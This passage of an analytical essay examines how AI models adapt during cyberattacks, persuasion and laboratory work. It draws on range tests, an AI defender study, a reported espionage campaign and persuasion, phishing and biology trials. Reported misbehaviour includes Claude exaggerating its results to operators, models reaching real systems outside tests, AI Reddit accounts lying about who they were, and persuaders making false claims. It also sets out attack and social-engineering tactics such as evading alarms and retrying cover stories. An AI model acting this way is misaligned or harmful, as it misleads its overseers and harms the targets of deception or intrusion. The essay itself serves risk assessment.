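Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, but it never finished Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

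In a long chain of steps, a small improvement in each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. If every step had the same independent chance s of success, a model would finish all 32 with probability s³². Finishing 3 times in 10 corresponds to s = 96.3%, and 6 times in 10 to s = 98.4%, so about two more percentage points per step would double the success rate. This calculation is simplified, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them. With only ten attempts for each version, luck may also explain part of the difference between them.

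AISI warned that these networks are easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The missing penalty could matter a great deal. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attempt. An intruder would then get through all 32 without an alarm only 19% of the time, and a model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an unguarded network would finish about 12% on a guarded one. With a 1% chance of an alarm per step, it would finish about 43%. A model that has become better at attacking but not at avoiding alarms may therefore improve much less against a guarded network than in tests.

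AI models have improved quickly at cyber tasks, even by the standards of AI progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

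### A network without a planted way in

AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped its twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

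The models received only a goal. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen anything like this on its earlier ranges.

This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn what it needs about an unfamiliar network during the task. As with ARC-AGI-3, the ability came from changes OpenAI made between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

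GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it is almost certainly reliable on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. The runs are weaker evidence about other networks. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of the protections built into Windows. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

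No one responded to the attack either, because Zero Energy ran automatic protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At those speeds, staff on duty would have had at least 15 hours to notice the attack.

Whether they would notice depends on how well a model avoids detection, and newer versions may not have improved much at this. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular also found that Astra was unable to attack fully hardened targets successfully. That seems to conflict with AISI's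 result, but the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

OpenAI's safety framework classes a model as Critical if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Zero Energy comes close to testing this ability, but nobody was defending the target.

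### The same attacker with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders to simulated networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, which had to discover each network for itself. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. On the two more realistic networks, the defender had full documentation, administrator access and a 30-minute head start.

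On the two simpler networks, the researchers counted flags, hidden pieces of text that prove the attacker has reached a machine. On the others, they counted the computers the attacker fully controlled. The table shows the best defence on each network.

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers, 60-minute limit | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 computers, 60-minute limit | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
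| Company network | 11 of 13 computers in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | 16 computers in about 48 h | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

The paper's introduction gives the undefended success rate on the 30-computer network as 100%, but its detailed results show 20 flags out of 30. With the defense, success fell to zero, which is a large drop from either figure.

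On these two simpler networks, the defenders mostly fixed the weaknesses before the attacker could use them. An undefended network lost its first flag after 22 or 29 minutes, but the defenders secured the machines within 3 to 15 minutes. They did not need to learn from the attacker's moves. A defender on only one machine helped much less. The attacker still took four of the six flags on the small network and 18 to 21 on the large one, because it could go through other machines with the same weakness.

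In the successful defence of the 30-computer network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured what the attacker captured, but not whether ordinary users could still work. Few companies would accept a defence that also shuts out their customers. In one run, a defender locked itself out of the machine it was guarding.

Both sides adapted more in the company network. Opus 4.6, as defender, changed the passwords throughout the network and blocked the attacker's address. But it did not properly secure the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker found a new administrator password in these records and used it to gain control of the network. It could not have learned this password in training, because the defender created it during the task. The sceptic's premise that fixed-weight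 models learn little within a task was therefore false here, even though the opponent was changing the conditions.

The defender did slow the attacker down. The attacker took almost three times as long to succeed, and the number of computers it captured fell from 11 to 6. But the figure of 11 comes from the more successful of two undefended sessions. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker also captured six. Longer attacks also caused the attacker to lose information. In sessions of more than eight hours, the harness had to condense the attacker's context, which lost passwords and other findings, and the attacker repeated work it had already done. Keeping separate notes for each machine reduced this problem but did not solve it.

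The military exercise had the most impressive result, but it compared runs of very different lengths. In the undefended network, the attacker captured 16 computers in about 48 hours over several sessions, but only three in the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The researchers ended the defended run after less than seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. A fairer comparison is therefore something like three computers captured in the undefended network and none in the defended one.

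In that exercise, Opus 4.6 noticed the intruder after 32 minutes and had contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block, and even wrote its own tools, but failed. However, alias2-mini also lost no computers, even though it put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other protections already in place stopped the attacker that time, and they probably contributed to the Opus result too.

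Each defender had only one run on each of the two realistic networks, so a difference of a few computers could easily be chance. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they would against a quieter attacker. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security firm, and the others for CYBER RANGES, which sells training exercises. The conclusions that such exercises need AI defenders, and that a small model can do the job, suit both companies.

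The paper predicts that defenders will keep pace because both sides can use the same improved models. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, is less hopeful. He thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The experiments suggest one reason is that a defender with administrator access can mistakenly shut down the network it is meant to protect, whereas an attacker's mistake usually wastes only a little time.

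Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, tested weaker language models, with between 0.6 and 70 billion weights, in a simulation where five defending programs restored machines, isolated parts of the network and set up decoys. On their own, the models could not sustain an attack. They did better when they planned for a second program that had learned which actions to take through reinforcement learning. That program had practised in the same simulation, much as the Go adversary had practised against KataGo, so its success depended a good deal on learning before the task.

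### Eighteen models and one harness

In September 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen published a test of nine American and nine Chinese models on a defended company network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes the results. Each model worked from a computer and ran one command at a time, with no supporting software. Half of the score came from progress through the network and half from finding flaws in programs.

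Claude Mythos scored 80, compared with 49 for Grok-4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it started with a stolen employee password, it took control of the network on every attempt and found its own way to gain greater privileges. Three other models also gained full control in this easier version, but only Claude Mythos succeeded from outside without a password.

It isn't clear how much of a defence these models faced. Booz Allen used security logs and intrusion sensors to check what each model had done, but The Next Web does not mention anyone acting on the alarms. The test may be closer to Zero Energy than to an attack on a network whose defenders respond.

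Claude Sonnet 5 finished 15th in the ranking with a score of 13, but it rivalled Mythos after Booz Allen gave it a harness designed for attacks. Such a harness keeps a model on its task, helps it recover from failed commands, and connects single actions into a long operation. As with ARC-AGI-3, much of the model's apparent weakness came from the software around it, which an attacker can improve without waiting for retraining.

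Harnesses may help less with flaws that nobody has found before. Almost every model recognised a flaw that Booz Allen had planted, but the nine leading models all scored zero on a real, unknown flaw in a large software library. Booz Allen also reports that Mythos understood this flaw well enough to exploit it, but does not explain how that fits with a score of zero. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, which later found its way through a network with no planted route.

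Booz Allen expects most of the 18 models to reach Mythos's level within six months, which is about as long as the longest retraining delay among recent releases. It published this forecast alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, and says its countermeasures cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. Both statements help sell the product, which is a reason to give them less weight than AISI's results.

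### Attacks on real networks

Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

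Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The human operators chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from exploring a network to attacking it and what data to take. They stepped in too rarely to have told Claude how to handle every unexpected error or unfamiliar machine, but they made the decisions where a mistake would have mattered most. Claude also exaggerated its results. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its reports.

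The campaign is therefore poor evidence that an AI acting alone could have done the same in 2025, but better evidence that a small group of people could attack many more organisations than before. Anthropic is also the only source for what happened. The company detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days closing accounts and warning victims while it worked out the extent of the operation. An attacker who depends on a commercial model runs the risk that the company will see the work in progress and withdraw the tool, a risk that an attacker using an open model avoids.

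Open models played a large part in AI-driven hacking by autumn 2026. AISI found that they lagged behind the leading commercial models on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It attributed the low cost of these attacks to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that one such attack program was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

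The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that these attackers exploited. It said their tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't, but made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. It also said the agents learned instantly from their failures. It gave no measurements, but one would expect this of a model that reads an error message and changes its next command. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter.

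During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems outside the tests. Martin reports that in most cases they used basic means such as exposed passwords. The models had to recognise familiar weaknesses in networks they had not seen before, which depends mainly on what they learned in training, but they did not have to discover new techniques during the task.

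### Flaws that stay open for months

The NCSC says that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen, but many organisations adopt such practice slowly or not at all. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection may go unnoticed for years, and attackers can still exploit a flaw with a published fix at any organisation that has not installed the fix.

The sceptic's claim about slow retraining has little force for such weaknesses, because a new version has plenty of time to get better at finding them before system owners fix them. If a weakness lasts two years (D = 104 weeks), retraining helps in 91% of encounters in the timescale model when the delay is 9 weeks, and in 74% when it is 27 weeks.

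Published flaws need a small change to the model, because organisations fix them at different times. Suppose that half of the networks still open to a flaw fix it every H weeks. The share of the total exposure that remains after a delay of T weeks, counting each open network for each week it stays open, is

2^(−T/H).

With H = 10 weeks, 54% of the exposure remains after 9 weeks and 15% after 27 weeks. The average network in this example stays open for about 14 weeks. If every network stayed open for exactly that long, none would be left to attack when a new version arrived after 27 weeks. Most of the opportunities for late-arriving models therefore come from the slowest organisations. With H = 26 weeks, 79% of the exposure remains after 9 weeks and 49% after 27 weeks.

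An attacker may not need to wait for retraining to exploit a flaw that is already public, because a model can read a description of the flaw in its context on the day of publication. Retraining contributes the more general skill of understanding such descriptions and recognising affected systems. Public flaws are one of the easiest cases for combining slow and fast learning, because the new facts fit in the context and build on concepts the model already has.

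AI also helps software makers find and repair flaws before attackers use them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports an early November speech by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. Horne said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit flaws, but the NCSC reported the increase in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later.

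Whether this repair work makes networks safer depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) urged organisations to prepare for a large number of fixes to problems that had built up over decades. If AI finds twice as many flaws but organisations install fixes at the same speed, each flaw stays useful to attackers for just as long, and they have twice as many to choose from. If the extra work overwhelms the people who install the fixes, H also rises. Automatic updates would lower H, and if every network fixed a flaw within a week, even the fastest retraining would finish too late for attackers to use it.

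### One target or a thousand

A criminal can also make up for a low success rate by trying many targets. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting into a randomly chosen network and each attempt costs $20. Attacking a thousand networks costs $20,000 and succeeds about twenty times, while a human team with the same odds and time for only fifty can expect one success. The agent doesn't need to learn from the 980 failures, and it hardly matters if most of them set off alarms. The lower costs and greater persistence that the NCSC reported are what make this method work.

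The spy cannot spread attempts in this way, and a failed attack may put the target on guard, so the agent needs to learn quickly and quietly. In the attack on the simulated company network, a model from early 2026 found a new route after the defender had changed the passwords. Zero Energy shows that later models can find a route through much stronger protections when nobody responds. No published test has yet combined the later models, a hardened network and a capable defender. This combination matters most for hospitals, power companies and others that attackers may single out.

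Even the criminal faces opponents who adapt if the victims warn one another. Suppose the agent tries fifty of its thousand networks a day, and after two days has got into two. If a warning then leads half of the remaining vulnerable networks to fix their weakness, the agent can expect nine more successes instead of eighteen. A warning that takes three weeks prevents nothing, because the agent finishes in twenty days.

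## Persuading people in conversation

The sceptic's other example of a task that retraining can't help with was an agent trying to persuade a wary official to hand over a password. People seem to require the most adaptation of any target, since no two are alike and anyone can change their mind mid-conversation.

An agent can adapt to a person in several ways. It can reply to what the official says, for instance by answering an objection about security rules. It can tailor its approach to facts it already had, such as the official's age, job or politics. Or it can learn from failed attempts on that official and return with a new story. A model with fixed weights could do any of these if it has the relevant information in its context. Researchers have tested replying and tailoring in large experiments, mostly on political opinions. Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of learning from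 failed attempts on one person.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

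Each participant rated three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. In the study, the effect was 8.34 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.60 points for a model also told to rely on facts and evidence, which is 2.26 points (27%) more. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved by ten, or that a fifth of them moved by fifty and the rest didn't move.

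The table shows what various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a fixed 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Newer post-training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model choosing the replies, open models | 2.3 |
| A second model choosing the replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
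| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training on records of persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The second model in the table is a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. The reward model thus chose replies for each person using what it had learned from other people well before the conversation began. It raised the persuasive effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

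Developers lose little by waiting a few months to retrain, because if facts and figures persuade people this year, they will probably still do so next year. Getting the data is harder, because an ordinary chat record doesn't show how far the user's opinion moved. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in this research, withholds most transcripts from a later set of experiments, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Fundraisers and fraudsters don't have this difficulty, because they can see whether each conversation brought in money.

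Commercial models also differ in persuasiveness without special training for it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven of them in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, and overall the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

Some of the gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. Across the 2025 experiments, an automated check rated 81% of the models' factual claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to rely on facts and 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

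The falsehoods were probably a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. A model that produces dozens of claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones that help its case.

### Replying to people or giving them more to read

The advantage of conversation over a fixed message includes the effect of giving people more material, as well as any effect of replying to them. A conversation of seven exchanges contains far more material than a 200-word message. In the 2025 experiments, each extra factual claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion, so ten more claims could account for the whole advantage. A cleaner test of the effect of replying would show some participants the AI's side of a conversation with somebody else.

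In an earlier experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages changed people's attitudes, but that neither tailoring the messages nor replying to people was much more persuasive than a single generic message. The later experiments were much larger, so their estimate of about three points is better, but it is an upper limit on what replying contributed.

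Skilled humans are a useful comparison for AI because they can also reply to what someone says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,923 participants with either an AI or a human persuader in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and ordinary members of the public by 8.2.

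The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, and by slowing down some of the AIs and limiting the length of their messages.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
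| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

(The debaters' gap is larger here than the 4.6 points above because the table compares them only with the AI in their own experiment.)

The restricted AI could still read and answer everything its partner wrote, but it lost its whole lead over the coached debaters. This suggests the unrestricted AI won by saying more, not by understanding the person better. The restrictions cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

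The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, however. Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, from about three to fewer than five. They were then as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about twelve. The debaters evidently persuaded more with each claim, perhaps because they chose claims to suit the person, though the experiment can't show this.

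Another experiment suggests that longer conversations with more claims are not always more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling it to be concise halved the length of the conversation and removed about a third of the claims, with no detectable loss of effect, but telling it to argue without evidence made it clearly less effective.

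Of the methods in these studies, the coaching also comes closest to learning from failure. Each debater could see how much every earlier conversation had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have said at any point. This is better feedback than a fraudster or a canvasser gets, but it improved the debaters' results by only one point, which may be due to chance. The debaters were also learning about people in general, since they did not go back to the people they had failed to persuade.

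### Raising money for charity

Changing what people do may require different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports an earlier set of experiments in which the conversations with the most information were less effective at getting people to act.

For their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 a narrower instruction, to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. They compared it with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person, just over three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. In the first version of the study, the ratio was nearly three. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true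 effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* that people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations. The canvassers also had to work by text, without copying and pasting, though much of their experience was presumably in speaking to people. The result is good evidence that an AI can affect small decisions in a chat window, but not that it can persuade someone to reveal a password or make a large bank transfer.

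### Facts known in advance

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring messages to participants in 2025. In the first, the model could read the participant's initial rating and reasons for it. In the other two, they trained either the persuading model or the reward model on such information, along with age, gender, education, politics and other details. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

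The gain may be small partly because people explain themselves in conversation anyway. If someone opposes a new railway because it would pass their house, they will probably say so in their first or second message, and a model without a profile can then respond to it. The experiments measured how much it helps to know such things beforehand, which is less than how much it helps to know them at all. Private details may also matter less to people's opinions about public policy than to their decisions to trust a stranger.

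A covert experiment on Reddit found a similarly small effect. Researchers in Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Eagleman reports in *When the bots came to debate* that giving the accounts a rough profile of the user raised their success rate from 17% to 18%. The accounts did well with or without a profile. Linch reports that they ranked around the 98th percentile of users, although the same model, GPT-4o, had only reached about the 78th when contractors rated its written arguments in an OpenAI test. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a rape victim. An ethics committee would normally forbid this, so we can probably learn little from most experiments about how persuasive a model is when it can deceive people freely.

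Researchers have begun to test chatbots that use signals people don't put into words. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot in virtual reality while a headset measured their heart rate and pupil size for the chatbot to use. This is an example of adapting within a conversation, but 24 people are too few to detect a gain of a point or two.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

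A manipulator might spread persuasion over months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The rest used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

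The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views differ), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 21 points can't be compared with the effects of around 10 points in the other experiments, because those used a scale from 0 to 100.

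The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to make its argument, and most people probably don't discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot very often. The result is therefore weak evidence that people resist covert argument, and better evidence that a chatbot gets few chances to attempt it. More learning would not have given the chatbot more chances. Someone running a campaign against one person can often create the chance, as a fraudster does by writing first and choosing the subject.

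Getting people to reply may still be hard. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7% of them replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed in contact for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 voters texted. If the chatbot moved each of them by 10 points, the average shift among all the voters texted would be about 0.02 or 0.03 points. A fraudster can tolerate such a low response rate, but it is a serious obstacle for someone who needs one particular official to reply.

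The effect on opinions also fades. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

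A simple calculation shows what this means for a long campaign. If every conversation adds g points and a share r of the total remains when the next one starts, the shift just after a conversation approaches

g / (1 − r).

With monthly conversations, g = 10 and r = 0.4, the limit is 10/0.6, or 16.7 points. A year of such conversations would have only two thirds more effect than the first one alone. The calculation probably underestimates how much the effects accumulate, because the measured effects faded more slowly after the first month. It also assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested. The person may be tired of the subject by then, or may have come to trust the agent.

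### A person who is on guard

All of these experiments measured average opinion among people who had agreed to talk, so they may be weak evidence of how an official who has reason to be suspicious would respond. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Getting an official to reveal a password usually takes manipulation.

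Disagreement alone doesn't protect people much against persuasion. Among participants who at first opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked with an AI came to support it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with the various groups of humans. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. However, people risk nothing by changing their opinion on public policy, while an official who gives away a password may lose their job.

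The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9 points. The warning had no detectable effect, though the data are consistent with it reducing the AI's effect by up to about six points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little teaching gave some protection. Neither experiment is much like fraud, where a warned person can end the conversation.

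Research on fraud is closer to the official's situation but much smaller in scale. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues tested deceptive emails on 101 volunteers. An AI system looked up its targets online and wrote each one an email, and 54% of recipients clicked the link. Emails from human experts did equally well, while generic phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. The AI could not adapt during the attempt, because each person received a finished email. It succeeded through general writing skill and research on the target, though the experiment doesn't separate the two. Clicking a link is only the first step in most frauds.

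Romance fraud depends far more on conversation, since the fraudster may spend weeks gaining the victim's trust before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) had volunteers exchange messages for a week with either a human or an AI agent. At the end, 46% did what the AI asked, while 18% did what the human asked. This is the best evidence here that a model with fixed weights can build up influence over one person across many conversations. However, the study was small and the request was harmless, and the AI may have been more persuasive because it was attentive and always available, without learning anything particular about its partner.

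None of these studies let an agent try again with someone who had refused. The journalists did try again, returning to the shop agent with forged documents. A toy example suggests how much another try can help. Suppose an official would believe only one of five cover stories, and the agent has five tries. If it picks at random each time and forgets what failed, it has a 67% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.8⁵). If it remembers which stories failed and avoids them, it is certain to succeed.

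Now suppose each failure carries a 30% chance that the official stops answering. The agent with notes then succeeds 55% of the time, and the agent without them 43%. Notes therefore add only 12 percentage points, compared with 33 when failure doesn't arouse suspicion. If better training raised the agent's chance of choosing the right story first from 20% to 40%, its success rate with notes would rise from 55% to 67%. Better preparation can therefore help about as much as learning from failure when the target is suspicious.

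The toy case assumes that one of the stories will work. But many organisations tell staff never to give out a password, or to call back on a number from the staff directory before acting on an unusual request. An official who follows such a rule can fully believe the caller and still refuse, so the agent would have to get around the rule, perhaps by taking over the telephone number or finding a colleague who ignores the rule.

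## Laboratory work with slow feedback

A mistake in a biology laboratory may not show until cells have had a week to grow, whereas an intruder on a network usually gets an error message within seconds. Experts have to wait as long as novices, and a model advising them gets the results no sooner. A project may therefore allow only a few rounds of trial and error, but it may also last long enough for a better model to come out.

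A model could be misused to guide someone with little training through the work of making something dangerous. Researchers study this risk with harmless substitutes.

### Why a written method is not enough

Written laboratory methods leave a lot out. Materials may differ from the original ones, a machine may run slightly warm, or a step may fail with no visible sign. Biologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words.

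Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, rank these skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience gives less protection than many people assume.

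When a person works with an AI adviser, the two share the job of adapting. The person notices that something looks wrong and describes or photographs it, the model suggests a cause, and the person tries a remedy. But the model can only diagnose what the person reports, and a novice may not know what to report.

Slow feedback makes a good first guess more valuable. If an adviser has a 25% chance of naming the right cause each time a step fails, the repair takes an average of 1/0.25 = 4 rounds, or four weeks if each result takes a week. Raising the chance to 50% would cut the average to two weeks. The same improvement would save an agent in a computer network a few seconds.

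### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of such advice, a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual filters for dangerous biology questions switched off.

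The participants had five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no methods, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Completed the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
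|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people out of 77 succeeded, against five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

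The models did seem to help with growing cells. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and on average they did so about six days earlier. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But using the models more did not predict success, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

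### New versions during the project

Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, six weeks into the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The trial can't show what these models added, but it does show that new model versions can become available during a laboratory project.

At the pace of autumn 2026, a developer releases a new version about every ten weeks. If an eight-week project starts at a random moment, there is an 80% chance that a new version will come out during it. With three developers on unrelated schedules, the chance of at least one new version is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%.

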